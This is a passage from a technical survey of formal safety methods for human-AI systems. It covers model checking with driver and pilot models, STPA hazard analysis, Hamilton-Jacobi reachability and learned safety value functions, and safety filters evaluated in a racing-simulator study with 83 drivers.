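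The next step is to combine the automaton with models of the two cars, the sensor errors and the automation's possible actions. This produces a game between the automation and everything it doesn't control, including the driver. The tool UPPAAL searches for a strategy that wins whatever the other side does. In principle, a solver can start by removing every state in which the following car has reached the car ahead. It can then remove every state from which the other side can force the game into a removed state, and repeat this until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, a safe controller exists.

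The resulting controller does not intervene when there is no danger. It prompts the driver to look again if the headway or the time to collision becomes too short, and it brakes if the risk becomes critical.

If no safe controller exists, the designers can give the automation more actions or refine the driver model. A finer model could, for example, distinguish an inattentive driver, who needs the car to brake, from an attentive one, who needs only a prompt. If the tool finds a controller, the designers test it with the full ACT-R driver and feed any failures back to L*. This process is not guaranteed to finish, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied it in their case study.

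The proof covers very little variation in human behaviour. The automaton is deterministic, so it always responds the same way to the same sequence of headways, and the action bound contains a single response in each situation. The formal goal is also weak, because a car that stops and never arrives would meet it. When there is no danger, the car should apply the acceleration that the driver chooses, but in two such steps of the published simulation excerpt, the driver chose −2 and 0 and the car applied 1. Either the columns record slightly different moments or the simulation doesn't follow the controller's stated rules.

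### A contract for the pilot

Checking a large system all at once can take too much time and memory. Engineers can instead give each component a *contract*, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. A tool proves the system's requirements from the contracts without examining how each component works.

In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025), Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues write such contracts for a pilot and a software assistant that monitors an aircraft's position sensors. They describe the components and their connections in AADL, a standard language for embedded systems, and use the AGREE tool to write and check the contracts. The contracts guarantee that the assistant will classify a sensor as unreliable if its error is dangerously large, and that the pilot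 will respond to each alert within a set time.

They then deliberately broke the pilot's contract by having the pilot not respond. One requirement failed automatically, since it demanded a response. Another allowed the aircraft to keep using an unreliable sensor only if the pilot had disagreed with the alert, the sensor had just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor had been available a step earlier. The tool found a two-step counterexample in which none of these was true and the aircraft kept using the unreliable sensor while waiting for the pilot.

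Writing down the pilot's contract made it easy to ask what would happen if the pilot broke it. In flight simulations, the assistant could switch sensors by itself, which its design allows after five seconds without a response. But Ganeriwala and colleagues don't report a new proof that includes this rule. The contracts also leave out how the assistant learns when to issue alerts, although that learning changes what the pilot sees.

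### Finding properties worth checking

To use any of these tools, someone must specify what must never happen. One method for working this out is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain how to use on real projects in *STPA Handbook*. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises the steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or injuries. They draw the system as a set of feedback loops, then examine each command for ways it could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, given in the wrong situation, given too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to these unsafe commands.

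For the radiation machine, firing the beam before the power has dropped is a command given too early, which leads directly to the property that Bolton and colleagues checked. The method also suggests what to include in the operator's half of the model. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists common causes of unsafe human actions, including missing or delayed feedback, a wrong mental model and errors in written procedures.

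STPA can also cover AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the controllers in the diagram may be people, programs or agents based on language models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) expects commands with the wrong timing or duration to be particularly difficult, because people and AI can act at very different speeds. A model without a clock can't represent these errors.

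### Where exhaustive checking breaks down

Rushby showed how much a proof depends on the modelled behaviours by adding a rule that let the pilot's expectation flip at any moment, as if the pilot had misremembered the setting. The checker immediately found many errors in a design that had just passed. The design passed again only when the modelled pilot checked the light before every action and the property had to hold only after the pilot's own actions.

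Adding more human behaviour soon makes the model too large to check, a problem known as *state explosion*. If an engineer adds ten levels of trust, ten levels of fatigue and a memory of whether each of the last five alerts was true, the number of possible states is multiplied by 3,200. Model checkers can handle larger models by storing states compactly and skipping equivalent runs, but adding enough detail will still make the model too large.

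Language is even harder to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ possible messages of 20 pieces each. An engineer could sort messages into a few categories, such as "gives an instruction" and "asks for confirmation", but the proof would then depend on sorting every message correctly.

The requirements are also difficult to formalise. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents based on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a requirement is mistranslated, proving that the system meets it can give false assurance.

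Finally, speed, distance and time vary continuously. Engineers can round them to a few levels, as Hajnorouzi and colleagues did with headway, but two situations may round to the same level even though the car can still stop in only one of them. Some model checkers handle continuous quantities directly, but in 2013 Bolton and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables. Two cars on a flat road already have eight if the model includes each car's two position coordinates, speed and heading.

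## Computing the states from which failure can be avoided

Once someone has decided what counts as failure, engineers can compute, for each state, the largest margin to failure that the AI can guarantee at all future times, however the operator acts within the action bound. The states where this margin is zero or more form the safe set. With this method, engineers don't have to list every run of a car and its driver.

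### Values and needs

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, which they distinguish from what the person values. Values, such as a short journey or a pleasant tone, go into the objective that the AI maximises. Needs, such as staying uninjured, become constraints that must hold at every moment.

An objective allows safety to be traded for other goals. Suppose a route planner scores each trip by the minutes it saves and subtracts 10,000 minutes for a crash. It will accept a shortcut that saves two minutes and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, because the expected loss is only one minute. A constraint against crashes rules the shortcut out. Applied strictly, the constraint would also rule out most other roads, so the designer must specify which events the analysis treats as possible.

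A common compromise is to maximise the objective while keeping the expected total cost of violations below a limit. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) object that this still permits some violations and that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior knowledge of the environment.

### Failures that the AI can't observe

The true failure set contains every combination of world state and operator state that violates a critical need. It includes injury and financial ruin, but also psychological harm. The AI has no direct access to either state, so Bajcsy and Fisac state the requirement in terms of an inferred failure set $\mathcal{F}^{AI}$, which contains the latent states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred:

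$$z^{AI}_t \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The true and inferred sets can differ a lot for a chatbot. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, the chatbot may not detect how a racist microaggression affects a user.

If a harm leaves no trace in what the AI receives, a harmed user and an unharmed one produce the same latent state, and even a better algorithm can't distinguish them because the information is missing. If the designer counts that state as a failure because harm is possible, almost every conversation would be in the failure set and the safe set would be empty. Leaving the state out of the failure set means that the requirement can hold throughout a conversation that hurts someone.

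Designers can sometimes supply the information, for example by having a chatbot ask how the user is feeling, although people may not answer honestly. They could also apply the constraint to something observable that tends to precede the harm, such as a discussion of self-harm methods. The guarantee then covers the discussion, and its value depends on how closely the discussion is linked to the harm.

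Outcomes may also be measurable during training, even if the AI can't observe them in use. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) measure them for agents based on language models. They define failure by what happens in a simulated world, such as a collision or a shopping cart that exceeds its budget, and train a model to predict failure from the text the agent sees. Their analysis treats each latent state as corresponding to a single world state. In a footnote, they give the stricter condition that no world state compatible with the latent state is a failure.

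This approach needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many domains. For psychological harm, the simulator would need a trustworthy model of how a conversation affects a person, and building that model is much of the original problem.

### Where definitions of failure come from

Bajcsy and Fisac describe four sources, which differ in whether a need is shared or personal and whether anyone states it:

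| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by people in general | *Factory rules*, such as a developer's list of harmful responses | *Common sense*, such as not being electrocuted |
| Specific to one person | *Direct feedback*, such as a user reporting a severe allergy | *Need reading*, such as noticing that a topic distresses a user |

For common sense, they suggest asking a generative model. They showed an early version of GPT-4 a picture of a metal bowl in a microwave, and it identified a fire hazard. They also gave it a conversation in which an AI helped a user make popcorn while the user's parents were out. GPT-4 warned that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate covering it.

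As Bajcsy and Fisac say, this evidence is anecdotal, and current models are far more capable. But they asked whether the user could possibly have been harmed, and the answer would be yes for almost any conversation about cooking. A failure set built from such answers could be too large to be useful.

An AI that reads a user's needs may learn that a topic distresses them only by bringing it up, so it can protect them only from later mentions. Each new need also requires more computation, because it changes the failure set and therefore the value of many states. Pandya and colleagues trained their model for one fixed definition of failure and left changing that definition after training to future work.

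### Measuring the distance to failure

A *margin function* $\ell$ assigns each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For a car, it can be the gap to the nearest obstacle in metres. For the shopping agent of Pandya and colleagues, it is the budget minus the cart total. A conversation has no natural unit for distance from failure, so the designer has to invent a scale.

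If there are several needs, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, combine margins this way for a humanoid robot that must keep its balance and avoid obstacles.

The analysis has to use the combined margin for all the needs from the start, because a state can be in the safe set for each need separately and still not allow the system to meet them all. For example, a car may be able to avoid a pedestrian by swerving left, or an oncoming truck by staying right, but not both.

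### Safety as a game

The *safety value function* describes a game between the AI and a worst-case operator:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}}\; \min_{\pi^{H}}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(z_t).$$

Here $z$ is short for $z^{AI}$. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For one run, $\min_{t\ge0}\ell(z_t)$ is the closest the system ever comes to failure. The next minimum selects the operator policy, within the action bound, that makes this closest approach worst. The maximum selects the AI policy that does best against such an operator. The safe set is

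$$\Omega^* = \{z_0 : V(z_0) \ge 0\}.$$

If $V$ is negative, no AI policy can guarantee safety, though a careful operator may still avoid the failure. The game covers every operator the bound allows, hostile or not, without assigning probabilities to them.

The AI chooses first, and the operator responds. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* why safety analyses give the opponent the advantage of moving second. Whatever a pilot chooses, one of the possible gusts of wind will be the worst for that choice, even though the wind doesn't react to the pilot.

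The order in which the AI and the person commit to their actions can change the answer. Suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor, and they collide if both take the same side. If the robot has to commit first, the value is negative because the worst-case person takes the same side, but if the person commits first, the robot takes the other side and the value is positive. For an AI that gives advice, the cautious assumption that the AI commits first is also accurate, since the person acts after hearing the advice.

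### The Isaacs equation

The value function covers the whole future, which makes it hard to compute directly. The *Isaacs equation* reduces it to a single step. The derivation begins by separating the present from the rest of the run:

$$\min_{t \ge 0} \ell(z_t) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z_0),\; \min_{t \ge 1} \ell(z_t)\Bigr\}.$$

Nobody can change the present margin $\ell(z_0)$. From $z_1$ onward, the two sides play the same game from a new starting point, and the value of that game is $V(z_1)$. If the next state depends only on the two actions, then

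$$V(z) = \max_{a^{AI}}\; \min_{a^{H} \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)}\; \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\; V(z')\bigr\}.$$

The next latent state, $z' = f^{AI}(z, a^{AI}, a^{H}, o^{AI})$, also depends on what the AI observes, and the AI can't know this in advance. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore take an average over observations, written $\mathbb{E}$:

$$V(z) = \max_{a^{AI}}\; \min_{a^{H} \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)}\; \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\; \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{o^{AI}}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

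The term $\ell(z)$ is the current margin, and $V(z')$ is the highest minimum margin that the AI can guarantee from the next step on. The inner minimum keeps the smaller of the two, so safety later can't offset a failure. This is the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards over time. The operator's minimum ranges over the action bound $\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)$, and the AI's maximum ranges over all the AI's possible actions.

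In the version without the average, the AI in any state with $V(z) \ge 0$ has an action that leads to another state with $V(z') \ge 0$, whichever allowed action the operator takes. The safe set is invariant if the AI keeps choosing such actions.

### Thirty metres per second, 120 metres away

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when it alerts the driver to stopped traffic 120 m ahead. The driver brakes at 6 m/s² after at most $T$ seconds. The AI can do nothing more, so the value depends only on the driver's delay, and the worst allowed delay is $T$:

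$$V = d - vT - \frac{v^2}{2a} = 120 - 30T - 75.$$

For $T = 1$, which is close to the driver in the federal braking test, the margin is +15 m and the state is safe. For $T = 3$, the margin is −45 m, so the car would need another 45 m of road and would hit the traffic at about 84 km/h. The car, the road and the alert are the same in both analyses, so whether the state counts as safe depends on the assumption about the operator. The margin is zero at $T = 1.5$ seconds.

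The Isaacs equation gives the same numbers by working backwards in one-second steps:

| Seconds since alert | Gap | Margin if the driver brakes now | Value for $T=1$ | Value for $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 m | +45 m | +15 m | −45 m |
| 1 | 90 m | +15 m | +15 m | −45 m |
| 2 | 60 m | −15 m | | −45 m |
| 3 | 30 m | −45 m | | −45 m |

At $T$ seconds, the driver has to brake, so the value is the margin from braking then. In each earlier row, the driver can brake or wait, and the value is the smallest of the current gap, the margin from braking now and the value one row down. With $T = 3$, the state one second after the alert has a 90 m gap and enough room to stop, but its value is already −45 m because the driver may still wait two more seconds.

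Whether failure can be avoided also depends on what the AI can do. With $T = 3$, an alert 165 m from the traffic would have been just early enough. If the car could brake by itself at 6 m/s² as soon as it detected the traffic, and the driver couldn't override it, the margin would be +45 m for any $T$.

### The microwave as a two-by-two game

In the earlier example of the child and the microwave, the chatbot can suggest either a bowl or a microwave-safe bowl, and the child can pick a metal or a glass one. Let the margin be −1 if metal goes into the microwave and +1 otherwise:

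| Chatbot's message | Child takes metal | Child takes glass |
|---|---|---|
| "Take a bowl" | −1 | +1 |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | −1 | +1 |

If the child may take either bowl after either message, the worst case is −1 in both rows and neither message is safe. The second message helps only if the action bound excludes the metal bowl after that message. The worst case in that row is then +1, so the chatbot should send the second message. Excluding the metal bowl may be fair for a teenager, but a young child may not know that metal is unsafe in a microwave. For such a child, the chatbot would need another option, such as suggesting a cold snack.

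The example also shows a gap in the published equation. The equation's action bound depends on the latent state before the AI acts, so it is the same for both messages. To get the intended result, an analyst has to let the bound depend on the message too, or treat the message and the child's choice as two separate steps. Either change is easy, but an analysis of an AI that gives advice needs one of them, because advice works by changing what people are likely to do.

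### Solving the game on a grid

For systems with few variables, engineers can solve the continuous-time version of this game numerically, a method called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. They cover the state space with a grid and set $V = \ell$ at every point, which is correct for a horizon of zero seconds. They then lengthen the horizon $\tau$ in small steps:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} = \min\Bigl\{0,\; \max_{a^{AI}} \min_{a^{H}}\; \nabla V \cdot f(x, a^{AI}, a^{H})\Bigr\}.$$

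The function $f$ gives the direction and speed of the physical state $x$ as it moves, and the gradient $\nabla V$ shows how $V$ differs between neighbouring states. Their product is the rate at which $V$ changes as the state moves. The AI tries to maximise this rate, and the operator tries to minimise it.

The outer minimum stops $V$ from rising again as the horizon lengthens. Without it, the calculation would find only the states from which the system can be in failure at the end of the horizon. A simulated car that passed through an obstacle after two seconds could then count as safe at three seconds. A safety analysis needs the states from which failure is possible at any time within the horizon, which Bansal and colleagues call a *reachable tube*.

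The method handles curved, irregular safe sets and complicated dynamics, but the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables, 100 million for four, and $10^{16}$ for the eight variables that describe two cars on a flat road. Storing four bytes per point for the two cars would take 40,000 terabytes. Ganai and colleagues reported in 2024 that engineers had applied grid methods in practice to systems with at most six variables.

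Faster hardware helps within this limit. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a four-variable pursuit game on one workstation graphics processor in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, and in 222 milliseconds with 51. At the faster speed, a robot could recompute its safe set while moving, for example after widening the bound on the actions of a person who has behaved unexpectedly. But they say that the exponential growth is unchanged, and they still recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables.

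One way around the limit is to split a system into smaller parts and solve each separately, but this works only if the system has a suitable structure. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues also describe a faster method that needs no grid.

A grid solution keeps most of the original guarantee. It accounts for the worst allowed operator at every point, and its error shrinks as the grid becomes finer, though some always remains. Numerical choices can also matter. With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set for the four-variable game was about 7 percent smaller than the one from a standard program, mostly because the two programs extended the values beyond the edge of the grid differently. After Weekly and Bayen matched this and one other setting, the results agreed to within 0.6 percent. An engineer should therefore leave a buffer around the computed boundary. The result still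 depends on the equations of motion and the action bound being right.

### Learning the value function

A language model's latent state is far too large for a grid. In one of the driving tasks that Pandya and colleagues studied, the state had about 379,000 numbers, so a grid with only two values for each number would have about $2^{379{,}000}$ points. Instead, one can train a neural network to estimate $V$ from the state. The training program samples steps from simulated runs and adjusts the network until the two sides of the Isaacs equation roughly match.

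To include a worst-case operator, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest *self-play*. One network learns to choose the AI's actions, a second learns to choose operator actions that cause failure, and a third estimates the value. The second network replaces the minimum over the action bound, which would otherwise require searching every possible action.

Self-play can cycle without converging. In the corridor example, the robot learns to go left, the adversary learns to block the left, the robot switches to the right, and the adversary follows. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by making the adversary learn faster than the controller and by accounting for how both will respond when updating the value network. The paper proves that training converges if it starts close enough to a solution, but that solution only has to withstand small changes in either side's strategy. A very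 different adversary might still defeat the controller.

On a four-legged robot, a controller trained with the game-theoretic method withstood tugging forces better than one trained without it. The robot's state has 36 dimensions, six times as many as grid methods have handled in practice. But the test covered only the forces applied to the robot, whereas a grid calculation covers every force within the bound.

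Errors in the two action networks bias the value in opposite directions. If the AI's network chooses poor actions, the value comes out too low and the system becomes overcautious. If the adversary's network fails to find the worst response, the value comes out too high and dangerous states look safe. It is impossible to tell from the value alone which error is larger.

Pandya and colleagues measured such errors in a simulated driving task where a language model steered a vehicle around obstacles. They left out the adversary, so the AI maximised its margin against the simulator's ordinary behaviour. The trained model crashed or left the road in 18.8 percent of runs. A comparison system that received the true positions instead of a text description failed in 13.2 percent.

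The learned value correctly rated as safe 99 percent of the actions after which the model's own recovery attempt would succeed, but it rated as unsafe only 56 percent of those after which recovery would fail. Most of its errors were therefore unsafe actions rated as safe, even though the average quality of its ratings looked high.

Learning replaces a guarantee about every state in the model with evidence about the states visited in training and testing. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) propose recovering a guarantee by treating the learned policy as untrusted and having a supervisor check the actions it outputs during operation.

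### Discounting the future

Learning also runs into a mathematical difficulty, because the Isaacs equation can have several solutions. Suppose a system stays in one state forever, with a margin of 1. Its true value is 1, and the equation becomes

$$V = \min\{1, V\}.$$

Every number up to 1 satisfies this equation. If a network starts with an estimate of −5, training would never correct it, because both sides already match. Grid methods avoid the problem by starting from $V = \ell$, but a neural network starts with arbitrary estimates and keeps learning from them.

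Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a time-discounted equation that removes the ambiguity. With both players, and leaving out the average over observations, it is

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a^{AI}} \min_{a^{H}} V(z')\Bigr\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the run continues for another step. In the one-state example, the only solution is now $V = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each update removes a tenth of the error, so an estimate of −5 moves to −4.4 and approaches 1 with further updates. An update that always shrinks errors in this way is a *contraction*.

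The price is that the present margin now counts towards the value even when failure is certain. Suppose the margin is +1 until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps ahead, after which it stays at −0.5. The true value is −0.5 throughout, but the discounted value is

$$V_n = 1 - 1.5\,\gamma^{n}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state from which failure is certain in four steps has a value of +0.02, so it counts as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same happens when failure is 41 steps away, or about four seconds at ten steps per second. Raising $\gamma$ during training means that only more distant failures are missed, but each update then removes less of the error. Chen and colleagues point out that learning is stable only for $\gamma$ below 1 and accurate only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

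Their own method separates the two. It uses the margins that occurred over a random number of future steps, so it depends less on the network's estimates. On humanoid robots, it located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than the one-step method. However, it evaluates a fixed policy without a worst-case adversary.

In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) use a different discount, which multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. This doesn't change the margin's sign, so a certain failure never looks safe, however far away it is. They prove that the corresponding equation has a unique solution for a single controller with no adversary.

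When the task is to avoid failure over an unlimited horizon, this discount shrinks margins in the distant future towards zero, so every safe state has a value of zero. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure 40 steps ahead has a value of −0.007. The sign is right, but a small error in the network could easily reverse it.

Another option is to analyse only a fixed period. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards over a limited horizon and doesn't need a discount, so it can keep the exact objective. Its result covers only that horizon. This may be enough for a parking manoeuvre, but an AI companion's conversations can continue for months.

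### An average is not a worst case

Bajcsy and Fisac's Isaacs equation doesn't quite compute the safe set as they define it, because it averages over the AI's observations. Suppose the present margin is +1 and two observations are equally likely. One leads to a state with a value of +1 and the other to a state with a value of −0.5. The equation gives

$$V = \min\{1,\; 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5)\} = +0.25.$$

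The state counts as safe, although half the runs fail.

Whether the state counts as safe also depends on the scale of the margin. If the designer had given the failure a value of −2 instead of −0.5, the average would be −0.5 and the same state would count as unsafe. In a true worst-case analysis, only the sign of the margin matters. The dependence on scale is a particular problem for chatbots, where the designer has to invent the scale.

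The same problem arises in Pandya and colleagues' work and in the discounted game equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both of which average over what happens next. Learned methods tend towards averages anyway, because a network trained to minimise squared error on random outcomes learns their mean.

Ganai and colleagues warn that the expected worst violation isn't useful for hard constraints. They describe an alternative that replaces the margin with a score of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The value is then the probability of failure. With a worst-case operator added, the equation for a state outside the failure set becomes

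$$P(z) = \min_{a^{AI}}\; \max_{a^{H} \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)}\; \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{o^{AI}}\bigl[P(z')\bigr],$$

with $P = 1$ inside the failure set. If the +1 state in the example never leads to failure and the −0.5 state always does, this gives 0.5. A designer can compare that number with a stated tolerance, whatever the scale of the margin. But the calculation needs correct probabilities for the observations, and it no longer shows how close a safe run came to failure.

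A fully worst-case version would replace the average with another minimum:

$$V(z) = \max_{a^{AI}}\; \min_{a^{H} \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)}\; \min_{o^{AI} \in \hat{\mathcal{O}}}\; \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\; V(z')\bigr\}.$$

In the example, this correctly gives −0.5. The calculation requires a set $\hat{\mathcal{O}}$ of possible observations, which is as hard to choose as the action bound. The reduction in the guaranteed margin is sometimes small. In the braking example with $T = 1$, the margin falls from +15 to +10 m if the car's sensor can misjudge the gap by up to 5 m.

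The safe set shrinks much more if the sensor occasionally misses a stopped vehicle. A strict worst-case analysis allows for a miss at every step, so the alert never comes and no speed above zero is safe. The designer can exclude such long runs of misses from $\hat{\mathcal{O}}$, but their absence then becomes another assumption in the operational design domain. For a chatbot that reads web pages, the possible observations include almost any text, so the safe set could easily be empty.

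The computation also becomes harder. Random samples are enough to estimate an average, but a minimum depends on the single worst outcome. If that outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 samples. A training program would therefore need a second adversary to search for bad observations, and this adversary could miss the worst case, as the first can.

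Engineers can often measure a sensor's error rate but rarely know the probability of each human action, so treating sensor errors as random and assuming worst-case actions from the operator may be a reasonable compromise. But the resulting guarantee should state a probability of failure, which a positive average margin doesn't provide.

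## Correcting unsafe actions while the system runs

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set. It can check the AI's outputs or the operator's commands. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that an AI that instead followed its safest policy at every moment would probably be too cautious to help anyone.

### One action through the filter

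Bajcsy and Fisac divide a filter into three parts. The *fallback policy* $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ tries only to avoid failure and ignores the task. The *monitor* $\Delta$ predicts whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. The *intervention rule* $\phi$ lets the action through if the monitor's answer is yes, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. The simplest rule is a switch:

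$$\phi(z, a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \Delta(z,a) \ge 0 \\ \pi^{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In this example, the car from the previous section is travelling at 30 m/s but is now 150 m from the stopped traffic. The AI can only alert the driver. It tries to avoid needless alerts, so it proposes to stay silent for another second. The fallback policy is to alert at once, and under the action bound, the driver will brake at 6 m/s² within one second of an alert.

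The monitor calculates what would happen if the AI stayed silent now and alerted the driver a second later. The alert would come at 120 m and the driver would brake at 90 m or earlier. The car needs 75 m to stop, which leaves at least 15 m to spare, so the filter lets the AI stay silent.

A second later, the car is 120 m away and the AI proposes silence again. Waiting another second would delay the alert until the car is 90 m away, and the driver might not brake until 60 m, which is 15 m too late. The filter replaces the silence with an alert, and the car stops with 15 m to spare. The filter rejected the silence because no later alert could have prevented a crash, even though the crash would not have happened during that second.

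### What the filter theorem guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that covers every filter of this form. Suppose the monitor rates the fallback policy as safe in the initial state. Then the system never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the AI proposes and whatever the operator does within the action bound:

$$\Delta\bigl(z_0, \pi^{\text{safe}}(z_0)\bigr) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; z_t \notin \mathcal{F}^{AI} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

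The filter allows an action only if the fallback policy would still work afterwards. So at least one action, the fallback's own, is acceptable at the next step, and the same is true at every later step.

The argument doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its proposals, so a developer could retrain the part that chooses them without needing a new proof. But in Bajcsy and Fisac's design, the filter takes the AI's latent state as input, so a model with a different latent state would need a new filter.

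The theorem still holds if the fallback policy is poor, but the filter then intervenes more. If we could rely on the driver to brake at only 3 m/s², the car would need 150 m to stop and the alert would have to come at 180 m. The filter would intervene as little as possible if it used an exact solution to the safety game from the previous section.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions, and the car can crash if any of them fails:

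- **The monitor is accurate.** If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 m to stop. The filter left it 90 m.
- **The operator stays within the action bound.** A driver who takes three seconds to brake still crashes, although the filter did exactly what its designers intended.
- **The AI can recognise failure.** If the sensors miss the stopped traffic, the AI's internal state can look safe until the impact.

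The theorem's guarantee also depends on the initial condition. If the designer widens the bound to three seconds, even an immediate alert at 150 m is too late, and the guarantee does not apply.

### Correcting the driver

A filter can also act on the operator's commands. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for people driving in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The filter checks the driver's steering, throttle and brake inputs 30 times a second and can change them before they reach the car.

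The filter relies on a learned value function $Q(x,u)$, which estimates the smallest future margin if the car takes action $u$ in state $x$ and then takes the safest actions available. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. The safety value $V(x)$ of a state is the highest $Q(x,u)$ over all actions $u$.

Oh and colleagues trained the network for more than three weeks, on 12.8 million simulator steps. The simulator always restarts a car at a standstill, where almost nothing can go wrong, so the researchers had other policies bring the car up to speed and then push it into dangerous situations. Some of these policies imitated drivers who keep the throttle open when they should brake.

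A conventional filter leaves the driver in full control until $V$ reaches zero, then hands control to the fallback policy. To the driver, this is a sudden mode switch of the kind that has caused trouble in aircraft. Oh and colleagues instead pick the action closest to the driver's own, $u^{H}$, that satisfies a *barrier constraint*:

$$\min_{u}\, \lVert u - u^{H} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \ge \gamma\, V(x).$$

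The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining margin. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value can fall by at most 30 percent per step, so it never drops below zero. An acceptable action always exists, because the fallback's action has $Q = V$.

The braking example shows the difference. Suppose a car is 120 m from stopped traffic at 30 m/s, the driver never brakes, and each filter acts once a second:

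| Second | Last-moment filter brakes at | Smooth filter brakes at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2 | 6 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| 3 | 6 m/s² | 4.1 m/s² |

The smooth filter brakes earlier and more gently. How much earlier depends on how often it checks. At 30 checks a second with the same $\gamma$, it would not correct this driver until the margin fell to about 3.3 m, roughly a tenth of a second before the limit.

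The theory assumes an exact value function, but the learned one has errors. When Oh and colleagues searched all possible actions for the closest acceptable one, the results were not safe enough. They got better results by considering only mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback's action.

### A study with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people, mostly recruited at their university. Twenty-nine drove with the smooth filter, 29 with a last-moment filter based on the same value function, and 25 with no filter. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and five more minutes without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect all three groups.

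| | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Reported sense of control | No significant difference | Higher |
| Reported smoothness | No significant difference | Higher |
| Overall satisfaction | Higher | Higher |

The smooth filter brought failures close to zero, mainly by keeping cars on the track. It did not significantly reduce collisions compared with either of the other groups. Oh and colleagues had not trained it against an opponent that tries to crash, because a filter that guarded against such an opponent would never let the driver overtake. Here too, the designers had to narrow the action bound, this time for the other car, to make the system useful.

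The smooth filter intervened during 30.3 percent of driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-moment filter. But averaged over all driving time, it changed the driver's inputs less (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers seem to have minded the size of the corrections more than how often they happened.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter doesn't compromise control or comfort compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the smooth filter improves on the last-moment filter. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness, and a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate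 loss of control.

Drivers may also have come to rely too much on the filters. In the last session, without help, the unassisted group's lap times kept improving, while both filter groups became slower than they had been with help. The differences between the groups were not significant, but over-reliance would matter for safety because the action bound that suited drivers at first may be too narrow once the filter is switched off.

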